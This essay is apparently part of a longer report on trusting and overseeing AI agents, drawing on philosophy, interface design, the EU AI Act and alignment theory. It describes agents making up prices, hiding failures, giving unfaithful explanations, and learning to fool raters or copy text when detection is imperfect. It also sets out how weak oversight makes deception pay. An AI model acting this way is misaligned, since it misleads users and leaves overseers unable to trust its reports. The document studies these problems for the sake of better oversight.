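Goldman thinks an expert's past track record may be a layperson's best source of evidence about whether to trust that expert. Laypeople can sometimes check the record, because answers that only experts can work out at one time may be obvious to everyone later. For example, few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know.

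Users can later check some of an agent's answers in the same way. For example, the family will see the aquarium's real daily prices when it arrives. But if the agent leaves a recipe off a list, the user may never find out, so a track record based only on the errors users notice will make the agent look more reliable than it is. Agents are easier to test than human experts, though, because a tester can give them thousands of questions with known answers.

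Later critics object that applying Goldman's criteria well takes expertise, so the criteria cannot help a complete novice. This is a serious problem for judging arguments and credentials, but less so for track records whose results become clear to everyone. An overseer who has to choose should probably give such track records the most weight.

### Trust and reliance

Goldman's sources help a person estimate how likely someone is to be right, but many philosophers think that trusting someone involves more than this. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) draws the best-known distinction between trust and mere reliance. For Baier, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. People who trust someone can be betrayed, whereas people who merely rely on something can only be disappointed. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day,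 they would have been disappointed but not betrayed.

Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argued that people can rely on AI systems but not trust them. Some theories hold that trust depends on the other party's goodwill, which AI systems don't feel. Others hold that it depends on the other party being responsible for their actions, and AI systems can't be held to account as people can. A third group requires only a reasonable prediction of how the other party will behave. AI systems meet that condition, but Ryan holds that it describes reliance, not trust. He also worries that talk of "trustworthy AI" draws attention away from the people who build and use the systems, who do bear responsibility.

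Even if Ryan is right, an overseer can be justified in believing an agent, just as people are justified in believing a thermometer. But the overseer lacks some of the grounds people have for believing a human expert. A doctor may be careful because she cares about her patients or could lose her licence. An overseer who relies on an agent needs a substitute for these motives.

Accountability could be such a substitute. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, describe a three-phase process in which one party gives an account of its conduct and the other questions it, then passes judgment and may impose a sanction. They want software agents to take part in this process themselves, and expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it could face sanctions. Language models can already give accounts and answer questions, but sanctions are harder to carry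 over to them. An operator can take away an agent's permissions, which may protect other people, but it isn't clear that the prospect of losing them makes a current language model more careful.

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen describes a kind of trust that people can have towards objects as well as other people, and so rejects the idea that trust always concerns another person's goodwill. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without continuing to ask whether it is reliable. A climber trusts a rope by putting its strength out of mind and concentrating on the climb. People similarly trust the ground, their memories and their phones. Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because their attention is limited and they cannot keep re-examining everything they depend on.

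On this account, people can trust an agent without having decided to. The account describes an attitude but doesn't show when that attitude is justified. For example, a climber can stop thinking about a rope even when it is rotten.

Nguyen's view has an awkward consequence for interface design. Magentic-UI and similar systems show each step and ask for approval at intervals. If trusting means ceasing to check, an interface that constantly invites checking does not produce trust, although it may produce well-founded beliefs about particular steps. An interface can produce trust by leading people to stop checking, but a calm screen and a green tick do not justify that trust, so the justification has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier tests or independent audits.

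According to *Baier's Hume*, Baier thought that trust could go wrong either by weakening into constant vigilance and testing or by growing so strong that any checking seemed insulting. An agent can't be insulted, but a user may still feel that checking defeats the purpose of delegating.

One response is to separate checking from trusting. The climber can inspect the rope on the ground and then stop thinking about it on the wall. An overseer whose agent handles 200 price comparisons a month could thoroughly check 20 chosen at random and accept the rest without question. If the agent gets 5% wrong and the checks catch every error, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. On average, about nine wrong answers would remain among the 180 unchecked comparisons. This may be acceptable for aquarium tickets, where an error costs a few dollars, but not for deleting databases.

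### Whether transparency makes trust better placed

Showing an overseer more of what an agent did may not help the overseer decide whether to trust it. Onora O'Neill raised a similar concern about public institutions in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Transparency removes secrecy, but people who know that the public will read their records may write them to give a good impression. Readers may also receive more information than they can sort or assess. O'Neill thought the aim should be well-placed trust, which requires people to be able to judge whether a particular person or institution is honest, competent and reliable.

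A longer trace can leave an overseer with the same problem. A user who couldn't assess the agent's first stated reasons isn't helped by more of them. Marchal and colleagues note that people faced with complex explanations may ignore them, or may rely on the system too much because simply having an explanation makes them more confident.

Cranefield and Oren collect research that seems to contradict O'Neill, in which accountability raises trust by improving performance and signalling competence. But O'Neill was concerned with whether people trust the right things, and a rise in trust doesn't show that they do. A better reply is that records are useful even if most people never read them, because an auditor can use them to uncover a deception and warn everyone else. For agents, this works best when the surrounding software records the clicks and page contents automatically, because the agent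 then has less opportunity to shape the record.

*Transparency Is Surveillance* (Nguyen, 2021) argues that requiring experts to give public reasons for their work can change the work itself. Experts often act on reasons that only other experts can appreciate. A conservator may recognize a forged painting but be unable to give reasons that would satisfy a layperson. If she must justify every decision to the public, she can either invent acceptable reasons, which gives the public worse explanations, or limit herself to decisions that are easy to defend, which makes her decisions worse.

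Developers could put the same pressure on an agent by rewarding it for explanations that users find convincing. A coding agent might learn to make changes that reviewers readily accept and to avoid better ones that take longer to explain. It might also learn to give a simple explanation for a change it made for other reasons.

The best reply begins with Nguyen's concession that transparency is also how the public discovers corruption and bias, so society cannot do without it. Much of the work people give to agents also involves no expertise that having to give public reasons could distort. Requiring an agent to name the page where it found a child fare, for example, does not make its work worse. For more specialized work, an organization can have experts examine the reasons and summarize their findings for everyone else. Everyone else then depends on those experts, which brings back Goldman's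 problem of how to choose experts.

### Trust that trustworthiness causes

O'Neill's idea of well-placed trust is easier to test if it includes a claim about what causes the trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) counts a person's trust in an AI system as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes that trust. If the system became less trustworthy and nothing else changed, the person's trust should fall.

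They also hold that people always trust an agent to do something specific, which they call a contract. A user might have warranted trust that an agent reports prices correctly, but not that it stays within its permissions. Warranted trust can come from seeing that the agent's reasoning matches what the user considers sound, or from evidence about its behaviour, such as test results.

A designer could test whether users' trust is warranted by building two versions of an agent that reports aquarium ticket prices. Both have the same interface, but the first reads the child's price from the aquarium's website and the second makes it up. Suppose 80% of users trust the first version and 78% trust the second. The agent's trustworthiness then accounts for only two percentage points, and nearly all the trust comes from something else, perhaps the layout. If a new interface changes the figures to 80%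 and 30%, users' trust depends much more on whether the agent is trustworthy. A change that raised both figures to 95% would look like a success in a satisfaction survey, but it would make the problem worse because more users would trust the made-up price.

This causal standard differs from the reliabilist one. Suppose careful developers usually make both accurate agents and polished interfaces. A user who trusts polished agents will often be right, and a reliabilist might call the user's beliefs justified. But the trust is not warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because making the agent worse behind the same interface would not reduce it. The causal standard seems safer for judging trust in agents, since a careless developer can copy a polished interface. It is harder to apply outside an experiment, where nobody can change an agent's trustworthiness while holding everything else fixed.

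### Competence, falsifiability and virtue

Marchal and colleagues at Google set out what would make an agent trustworthy as a source of knowledge. Their framework covers "epistemic agents", systems that pursue knowledge without sustained human input and change the information people rely on. Such an agent should be competent, make falsifiable claims, and behave as an intellectually virtuous person would.

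Competence includes distinguishing established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping up to date. An agent that learns there is a new pope should revise what it believes about the Catholic Church's views, and one that learns of a price rise should adjust its savings. Marchal and colleagues want experts to set minimum standards in each field and test agents against them before wide deployment. A user can observe a single success or failure but can't tell from it whether the agent is generally competent.

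If agents come to know more than people in some field, Marchal and colleagues suggest judging the plausibility, testability and internal consistency of their reasoning, because no one will be able to score the answers. This is a weaker test, since reasoning can pass it and still contain a hidden error, such as an invented fare.

Falsifiability is the property a user can observe most directly. The agent should supply an audit trail showing its evidence, its tools and how it vetted its sources, and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. For the aquarium, it might report that the saving depends on the family paying the non-resident price and visiting only at weekends. The user can see whether the agent has stated such conditions and compare them with the family's plans.

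Marchal and colleagues also want the trail to report the agent's reasoning faithfully, but a user can't confirm that by reading the trail. They acknowledge that current models often produce plausible reasoning after the fact. A trail that names the page a fare came from is still useful even if the stated reasoning isn't faithful. An interface designer who can't guarantee faithful explanations can therefore still ask for more claims that users can look up.

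Marchal and colleagues count an agent as virtuous if it is reliably truthful, honest about the limits of its knowledge, and willing to revise its beliefs, whatever happens inside it. This avoids Ryan's objection about feelings, but it makes virtue hard for a user to observe. When an agent admits that it estimated a fare, the user sees one honest statement. To find out whether the agent always admits to estimating, someone has to examine the runs where it said nothing.

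There is some reason to expect gaps in what an agent checks. Marchal and colleagues describe current models as often overconfident, and say that they pursue accurate answers largely because of something external, such as a training reward. An agent might therefore check that a citation exists because training rewarded that check, and skip checks that were never rewarded.

The framework leaves only part of this to users. It compares agents with human experts, whose credibility rests partly on peer review, professional incentives and penalties for dishonesty. The equivalents for agents would include verifiable credentials, signed records of where information came from, and logs of exchanges between agents. Marchal and colleagues accept that these mostly show who produced something, not whether it is true. For example, a signed record can prove which agent supplied a fare even when the fare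 is made up.

### Where inspection can stop

Hardwig, Nguyen and O'Neill all allow a person to stop inspecting before seeing everything, but for different reasons. On Hardwig's view, people stop where their time or competence runs out. They can think independently about a few subjects, but would end up with worse beliefs if they tried to do so about all of them. Nguyen thinks people have to stop questioning most things in order to act at all, even things they could easily check. O'Neill thinks inspection is worth continuing only while it helps someone judge whether their trust is well placed.

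Philosophers disagree most about how much the individual overseer has to know. Goldman expects a layperson to have some evidence for preferring one source to another, while his critics doubt that a layperson can use that evidence properly. Hardwig considered the possibility that only the research community, and no individual, knows the result of a large physics experiment. The same could be true of an agent's work when one person knows what the user wanted, another has tested the agent, and a third has inspected the records. The user might then be entitled to say "we know" but not "I know". Someone who receives the agent's answer without access to the others' findings can't say even "we know" with much confidence, because they can't tell whether anyone checked the work.

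## Theory of interfaces: what a display can and cannot tell an overseer

An overseer learns most of what they know about a particular run from a screen, including whether anyone has checked it. A better display could therefore make the agent's work easier to judge. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, were asking how much a display can help long before AI agents existed, and their work on photocopiers and control rooms applies to agents too.

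Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988) describes two gaps between people and machines. The gulf of execution is the gap between what someone wants to do and the actions the machine allows. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system shows and what the user needs to judge. To cross this second gulf, a person has to perceive the display, interpret it, and compare it with what they wanted.

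Agents shrink the gulf of execution, because the user only has to type a request, but they tend to widen the gulf of evaluation. A parent buying aquarium tickets by hand sees the tick box for Washington residents before reaching the price, and knows at once whether it applies. If the parent delegates the task to an agent, they get a total and have to work out from the trace whether there was a tick box and what the agent did about it.

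Design can help at each step. An interface could put the child fare next to a link to its source, mark it as an estimate, and state in one line that the total assumes Washington residents. But someone can understand a display easily and still form a false belief, like the participant who relied on the clear but mistaken log of the pizza order.

### Unequal access to the situation

For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed pairs of people at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto as they used a photocopier with a computerized help system. The machine could detect little more than the buttons they pressed and changes to a few of its parts. It compared these signals with a plan its designers had written in advance, then displayed the next instruction. It could not detect the users' conversation or puzzled looks, and the users could not see how it had classified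 their actions. When they did something the designers had not foreseen, the next instruction sometimes still looked like a sensible reply, and the mistake could continue for several steps before anyone noticed.

A current agent has access to far more than the photocopier did, but the agent and the user each still lack information the other has. The agent doesn't know where the family lives unless someone tells it, so an Oregon family that asks about the Children's Museum will get a plausible resident price, much as Suchman's users got a plausible next instruction. The user can't see that the agent stopped scrolling before it reached the appetizers. Showing more of the agent's activity helps fill the user's gap, but the interface has to ask the user for information the agent lacks, such as where the family lives.

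Suchman also argued that plans do not determine what people do, and that people use a plan as a resource and improvise when circumstances require it. Agents improvise too, which is a problem for interfaces that ask the user to approve a plan before work starts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If a user approves the step "look up the child fare" and the agent can't find the fare, it may use an estimate that the user never approved.

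### The ironies of automation

If a plan is a poor guide to what the agent will do, the overseer could watch the work as it happens, but people do this badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants and aircraft where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch for failures. The more reliable such a system is, the less its display shows happening, and Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

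An alarm can do some of the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Similarly, an agent that fills in a missing fare with an estimate hides the one event that should have caught the user's attention, because the task continues without interruption. An agent that stopped when the fare was missing would be less convenient but much easier to oversee.

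Bainbridge also worried that operators who seldom control the plant by hand get worse at it, yet have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. She thought the early automated plants relied on people who had learned by running plants manually, and that later operators would lack this experience. And if designers chose the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check whether each decision is right, only whether it seems acceptable.

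Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from users' own reports, so the size of the effect on people who oversee agents is uncertain. The effect also depends on the task. A programmer who has spent two years approving an agent's code may well find it harder to spot a subtle fault, but people are unlikely to forget how to read a price list.

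### Calibrated trust

People who can't watch everything have to decide when to look, and their decision depends on how much they trust the system. John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) examines what makes trust rise and fall, leaving aside most of the philosophical questions about it. Lee and See wanted trust to be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do, and to have good resolution, meaning that it changes when the system's capability changes.

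An overseer who knows only an agent's overall success rate may trust it the right amount on average, but has no reason to check one action rather than another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent looks up 400 ticket prices. On 300 of these lookups the website shows every price openly, and the agent gets 90% right. On the other 100 the site hides a price behind a tick box, and the agent gets 50% right. The agent makes 30 errors on the open sites and 50 on the others, so its overall success rate is 80%. An overseer who sees only that figure and has time for 100 thorough checks can choose lookups at random, and will find about 20 errors. If the display marks the lookups that involved a tick box, the overseer can check those 100 instead and will find 50.

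Lee and See thought people base their trust on three kinds of information: how well the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. A display can supply all three. But people also rely on rules of thumb and on how the system makes them feel, so a tidy layout or a confident tone can raise trust even when the agent is no more capable. Lee and See therefore advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. For the aquarium agent, that might mean making an answer that contains an estimate look less finished than one that doesn't. But the designer has to know which features of a task predict errors, and that requires auditing earlier runs.

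### What effective oversight requires

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions that a person needs to meet to reduce the risks from an AI system. They hold that oversight is effective if and only if the person meets all four.

| Condition | What it means | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change what the system does, or its effects | The stop button doesn't work |
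| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, including the risks and what each possible intervention would do | The person can't tell that the output is wrong |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it through | The job is so dull that the person's mind wanders |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | An admissions officer uses the power to override in order to discriminate |

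On this account, someone with the first three is morally responsible for the outcome. So an organization that makes an employee approve an agent's work without giving them epistemic access can't fairly hold them responsible for the errors.

Epistemic access requires only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight, which can be less than a justified belief that the agent acted correctly. An operator who sees an agent start deleting files unrelated to its task can stop it without knowing whether the rest of its work was sound. By contrast, an auditor may have good grounds for believing, a month after the aquarium run, that the total was wrong, but by then it is too late to change what the family paid.

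Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen example factors that help or hinder the four conditions. Fourteen of them affect epistemic access, but only four of those are features of the system's technical design, such as explanations of its outputs or a tool that selects which outputs to review. The other ten, such as training, expertise, exhaustion and time pressure, concern the person or the workplace. None of the five technical features on the list affects self-control or intentions. The list isn't exhaustive and the counts don't measure how strong each factor is, but a designer who changes only the screen leaves most of these factors untouched. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives slightly more reason for hope about intentions. It suggests that designers may not be able to stop someone with bad intentions or conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but they can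 make the work more satisfying, which could encourage people to do it well.

A computer science seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl developed these conditions into a broader framework. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as signal detection. The overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and intervenes once there are enough of them. This requires that the relevant cue is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly.

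These requirements can be written as a simple product, although Gaube and colleagues don't do so themselves:

P(catch an error) = a × d × i

Here a is the probability that the display contains a cue to the error, d is the probability that the overseer notices the cue if it is there, and i is the probability that they interpret it correctly if they notice it. If a = 0.8, d = 0.5 and i = 0.7, the overseer catches 28% of errors. Displaying the whole trace raises a to 1, but if the extra text makes each cue harder to find and d falls to 0.35, the overseer catches only 24.5%. If the designer instead keeps the original content and improves the layout so that d rises to 0.8, the overseer catches about 45%.

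Even this improvement only modestly increases the confidence an overseer can justifiably have in a run. If, as before, the agent gets 80% of lookups right and the overseer passes 99% of correct runs, finding nothing wrong raises the probability that a run is correct to about 0.85 with the original display and 0.88 with the better layout.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers, because some cues never appear in a single run. A person overseeing in real time can correct one output. Developers can look for patterns across many runs and change the system, and compliance staff can enforce rules and contracts. No individual family could have discovered that the agent's assumption about residency varied with the website's layout, because that required comparing runs on several sites.

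### Displays on the agent's terms

Mitchell and colleagues argue that having a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can inspect the process independently. They object that developers instead build current agents to display their own processing on their own terms. The person sees plans, tool calls, passages of reasoning and requests for permission in the order the agent produces them.

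An approval request means that the agent's next action needs authorization, and it may come well after the point where the user's judgment would have been most useful. By the time Magentic-UI asks whether to buy the passes, the agent has already made up the child fare. It didn't ask for permission at that step because an estimate is easy to reverse.

The word "independently" also matters because the agent's own account may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures or gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions. They recommend comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. This can reveal a step the summary misdescribes, but it won't help if the log is wrong, as it was for the pizza order.

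Their complaint applies to some interfaces more than others. Magentic-UI displays the browser itself, and developers can open the files a coding agent has changed. The complaint is most accurate for an agent that works through remote services with no screen, where the user may have only the agent's messages to look at.

One alternative is to organize the display around what the person needs to understand. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for coding agents that shows a project as a diagram of what the software does, usually with no more than eight main parts. In an expense tracker, one part detects duplicate payments and another handles budgets. The interface highlights the parts the agent has just changed. Chou and colleagues argue that a useful display has to be selective, because showing all of an agent's activity is infeasible and what matters depends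 on the user and the task.

The diagram comes from the project's files rather than the agent's description of its work, so it is closer to the independent view that Mitchell and colleagues want. However, a language model reads the files and infers what the parts are and how they connect. If it misreads a file, the developer will see a clear but inaccurate diagram. Developers who tried the interface still used ordinary programming tools to verify changes.

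### What Article 14 asks of interfaces

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these ideas a legal duty. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with suitable interface tools. The aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The system must enable the people overseeing it to:

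- understand its capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

The EU AI Act leaves interface design largely open, with few technical specifications, as the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out in a talk reported in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues). The provider chooses measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Under Article 26, the organization that deploys the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require people who use AI privately, such as a family planning a trip to the aquarium, to oversee it.

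Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Under that law, the duties start on December 2, 2027 for systems with listed purposes, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Most browser and coding agents probably fall outside both groups unless someone uses them for a listed purpose.

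The list of abilities corresponds fairly well to causal power and epistemic access, but it doesn't expressly require an interface to show evidence from outside the system. A provider could therefore offer a stop button, a warning about overreliance and a readable explanation, and still leave the overseer dependent on the agent's account. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks contain little about whether people can realistically do what the rules require at each decision.

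### Words that secure approval and words that can be checked

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) examines what an agent's account must contain to be more than a request for approval. It distinguishes two uses of language when one party delegates work to another. What Lumbroso calls cybernetic language gets something done. "Pass the salt" succeeds if the salt arrives. Epistemic language conveys how things are, as in an explanation of why a proof works. It succeeds if it is accurate and the listener can check that it is. Both are legitimate, and most conversation mixes them. The problem is language that looks like an explanation but serves to secure approval, whether or not it is true.

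In Lumbroso's main example, an agent reports, "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version". A merge conflict occurs when two people have changed the same part of a program and someone has to decide which change to keep. Nobody can tell from the agent's sentence alone whether it is a true account of a considered choice or a phrase that tends to prevent further questions.

The difference is that, alongside the sentence, a reviewer can look at the two versions and the reason for choosing the newer one. Suppose the reason is that the older version still referred to a server address that no longer exists. That reason would have been different if the older version had been the right one to keep, so the reviewer can make a diagnostic check by looking for the old address in the older version.

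Lumbroso concludes from this that, for every consequential choice, an agent should state what condition would have changed it, in a form that a third party can test. For the aquarium, the agent might write that it used the resident price and would have used the standard price if the family lived outside Washington. A parent in Oregon would see the error immediately. "I used the best available price" would encourage the parent to approve without giving them anything to check.

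Lumbroso recommends recording five things for each choice: the options, the recommendation, the reasons for it, the level of confidence, and a "falsifier", meaning the evidence or change that would reverse the recommendation. It is easy to write down the consequence of a mistake instead, as in "If this is wrong, we lose a week", which doesn't identify what would show that the recommendation was wrong. When Lumbroso audited ten falsifiers that he and his AI collaborators had written in live use, all of them had this fault.

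Lumbroso contrasts this with a form used in criminal sentencing in Virginia. Judges saw a ticked box recommending some offenders for alternative punishment, while the risk score behind it was on another page. They could follow or ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, because both choices counted as complying with the guidelines. A study by Stevenson and Doleac found that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants 12–24% longer sentences than they gave white defendants. The pattern was visible across cases, but nobody could find the grounds for an individual sentence in the record. Lumbroso accepts that the study doesn't show whether requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap.

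### Testing whether a record predicts the agent's choices

An agent can invent a condition as easily as a fare. Lumbroso answers that a check might expose an invented condition, but only if the agent has recorded it. He proposes a reconstruction test to find out whether recorded conditions describe how the agent behaves.

In the first part of the test, a reader who took no part in the work receives only the record. The tester describes a change to the task and asks the reader to predict whether the agent's choice would stay the same, and to say what in the record supports that prediction. In the second part, the tester runs the same model version twice without showing it the record, once with the original instructions and once with the change. The tester then compares the two choices with the reader's prediction.

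Lumbroso illustrates this with an invented record about how a mobile app should keep its users logged in. The recommended method gives the app a digital pass that it renews regularly. According to the falsifier, the choice should reverse if a security review requires the company to be able to cut off access at the very next request. A reader should therefore predict a different choice when the tester adds that requirement, and the same choice when the tester changes only the app's colour scheme. There are four possible results:

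| | The agent's choice changes | The agent's choice stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reader predicted a change | The prediction was right | The condition may be invented, or the model may have been right to ignore it |
| Reader predicted no change | The choice may depend on something missing from the record, or the model may be unstable | The prediction was right |

The test should include changes that shouldn't matter, like the colour scheme, as well as changes that should reverse the agent's choice. Otherwise, a reader could score well by always predicting a reversal, without understanding the record. If the two kinds are equally common and the agent responds as it should, a reader who always gives the same prediction is right half the time. A reconstruction score of 60% would then be only slightly better than guessing, even if supervisors had approved 95% of the same records.

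The second part makes the test much harder to game, because a well-written record is not enough if the model's choices don't follow it. But a good score shows only that the record predicts the model's choices, not that those choices are based on true premises. An aquarium agent might use the standard price whenever the instructions mention Oregon, as its record predicts. If the instructions don't mention where the family lives, it may still assume Washington and give an Oregon family the wrong total.

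The test also depends on what the record preserves. A choice about login methods may depend mostly on the written instructions, which a tester can run again. The made-up fare depended on what the agent found, or failed to find, on a website that may since have changed, so the tester would also need a copy of the pages to repeat that choice. If an agent assumes residency without treating it as a choice, it will record neither the options nor a condition, and there will be no entry to test.

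The evidence for the proposal is thin so far. Lumbroso describes three successful episodes from his own work, including a mobile app that AI systems built for him in a programming language he didn't need to read. He presents them as illustrations, without controls, and says that a skilled user with a capable model might have done as well under any approach. He has not run the reconstruction test on any of them. The criterion still gives interface designers an easy way to get claims that a user can look up, but it is unknown whether it leads overseers to catch more errors.

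### Limits that better design could and could not remove

Better design can remove many of the obstacles in this section. An interface can put a fare next to its source, mark estimates, prompt for where the family lives, display the cart beside the log, show what would have changed each important choice, and highlight the kinds of run that fail most often. In each case, the evidence exists and the overseer could understand it, but the current display makes it hard to find or use.

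Three other problems remain however well the designer arranges the screen. One is that the information may be absent from the record. Let R be everything in the record and D a display generated only from R. If a correct run and a wrong run would be equally likely to leave any given record, so that

P(R | correct) = P(R | wrong),

then the same is true of the display:

P(D | correct) = P(D | wrong)

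In that case, the odds that the run was correct don't change when the overseer looks at D. A summary, a diagram and a full log differ in how easy they are to read, but none can contain evidence about the run that was never in R. Developers can sometimes fix this by recording more, such as how far down a page the agent scrolled. Other facts, like what the family had in mind when it wrote the request, won't be in any log of the agent's actions.

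A false record is a worse problem, because a clear display makes the false claim more convincing. The remedy is evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give a car's speedometer as a simple example of a device that supports oversight. Its reading doesn't depend on how fast the driver thinks the car is going. An interface that reads the cart directly from the pizza website would work the same way. This would improve what the overseer sees, but only because the designer has added a new source of evidence. Where no such source exists, the designer can at most label the claim unconfirmed.

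The overseer may also lack the expertise to recognize a visible error. Manheim and Homewood distinguish this from ordinary human fallibility, which further review can reduce. If each reviewer independently misses an error 40% of the time, three reviewers will all miss it only 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. But if none of them understands the kind of failure involved, all three will miss it, and adding reviewers who also don't understand it won't help.

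Explanations and training can supply some of the missing knowledge, but seldom in the time it takes to approve an action. Lumbroso could test whether his app did what he wanted, but he would have needed someone else to verify the reasons for its technical design. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) recommends that users be able to ask human experts when they don't understand an AI system's output, and holds that interface design alone cannot secure human control. An interface can include a way to contact a security engineer, but the organization still has to employ one and give them time to answer.

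## Alignment theory: overseers who know less than the agent

An overseer who lacks some knowledge is worse off when the agent has it. Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, has examined this case closely because developers often train models by rewarding outputs that people rate highly. This also rewards outputs that fool the raters. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour because they thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it.

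### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the general difficulty in 2016 as the informed oversight problem. To judge an action, an overseer may need to know what the agent knew when it chose that action. Suppose a developer trains an agent to write original stories, and an overseer scores each one. The agent could easily copy a passage from an obscure book, but to detect this from the text alone, the overseer might have to search every published book. An overseer who is cleverer than the agent, or a better judge of literature, still wouldn't know where the passage came from.

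Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. An agent A produces an output y, whose real value to the overseer B is U(y), and B gives it a reward B(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning roughly that A can't predict any error in it, then A gets the most reward by doing what is best for B. An agent that has copied a passage can predict an error, because it has information that would lower the score if B had it.

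Catching some of the copying may not be enough to discourage it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an honest story scores 0.6 on average, while a copied one scores 0 if the overseer finds the source and 0.9 otherwise. If the overseer finds the source with probability d, a copied story scores 0.9 × (1 − d) on average, which is more than 0.6 whenever d is below one third. An overseer who catches a quarter of the copies is therefore still training the agent to copy.

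The gap also matters to someone judging only a finished task, because a fact that only the agent knew may be a defeater, like the estimated child fare. The stakes are higher if the agent is defending a computer system against attackers, since the agent may leave open a weakness that the overseer would have to find without help.

### Ascription universality

Christiano's remedy is an overseer who knows, in effect, everything the agent could reasonably be said to know. He called this property ascription universality and tried to define it in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). His overseer is usually a question-answering system, such as a team of people with AI assistance, because he doubted that one person could keep up with a capable agent.

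The definition needs a way to say what each side believes. The overseer's beliefs are whatever answers it gives. The agent may not answer honestly, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. An observer could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves which positions it considers good. Or the observer could look at how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for a certain number, and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, it can be said to know that the number is prime. But the method must not itself work out the facts that it credits the program with knowing. For example, it shouldn't count a program that answers "yes" to every question as knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

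The overseer then has to do at least as well as the agent under every such ascription. Let E₁ be the overseer's estimates, E₂ the estimates ascribed to the agent, and E the estimates of a third person who is comparing them. The overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple piece of information Φ about the two sets of estimates,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

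In words, the third person's best estimate of X is what they expect the overseer's estimate to be, whatever they learn about what the two sides believe. Suppose they learn that the overseer estimates the aquarium saving at $60, while the agent's calculation implies $40. The overseer dominates if the third person would settle on $60 and would side with the overseer in the same way on every other question. The overseer doesn't dominate if the third person would move towards $40 because only the agent had seen the price page.

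The definition depends on whom the third person trusts and doesn't directly measure who is right. Christiano thought that requiring the overseer to be more accurate about everything was hopeless, because learning a true fact makes anyone less accurate about some other matters. He wanted to compare what the two sides know, but wrote that he had "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief". He did notice that people trust some calculations and not others that give the same result. They might believe a program that worked out an answer but not one that had the same answer written into it as a guess, a distinction that a reliabilist would also draw.

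The definition depends on a third person's trust, so it is subject to that person's limits. Christiano points out that Google's engineers could reasonably conclude that their AI system serves its users well, while a user with different beliefs could disagree. A convincing but invalid argument could also satisfy the definition, because the third person would trust an overseer who accepted it.

Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, reads the property as a kind of honesty, in which a system's explicit beliefs contain as much information as any beliefs that could otherwise be ascribed to it. But a model could count as honest by this standard even if its training process had searched for ways to deceive people and stored the result in the model as a fixed habit, because nobody would ascribe a belief to the habit. To close this gap, the overseer has to be able to follow the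 whole training process as well as the finished agent.

Christiano did not think any of the practical systems he listed would be universal without further mechanisms, and a user reading a trace in a browser is far from universal. We can still use the idea to assess any oversight arrangement by asking whether the agent has information that would change the overseer's verdict.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

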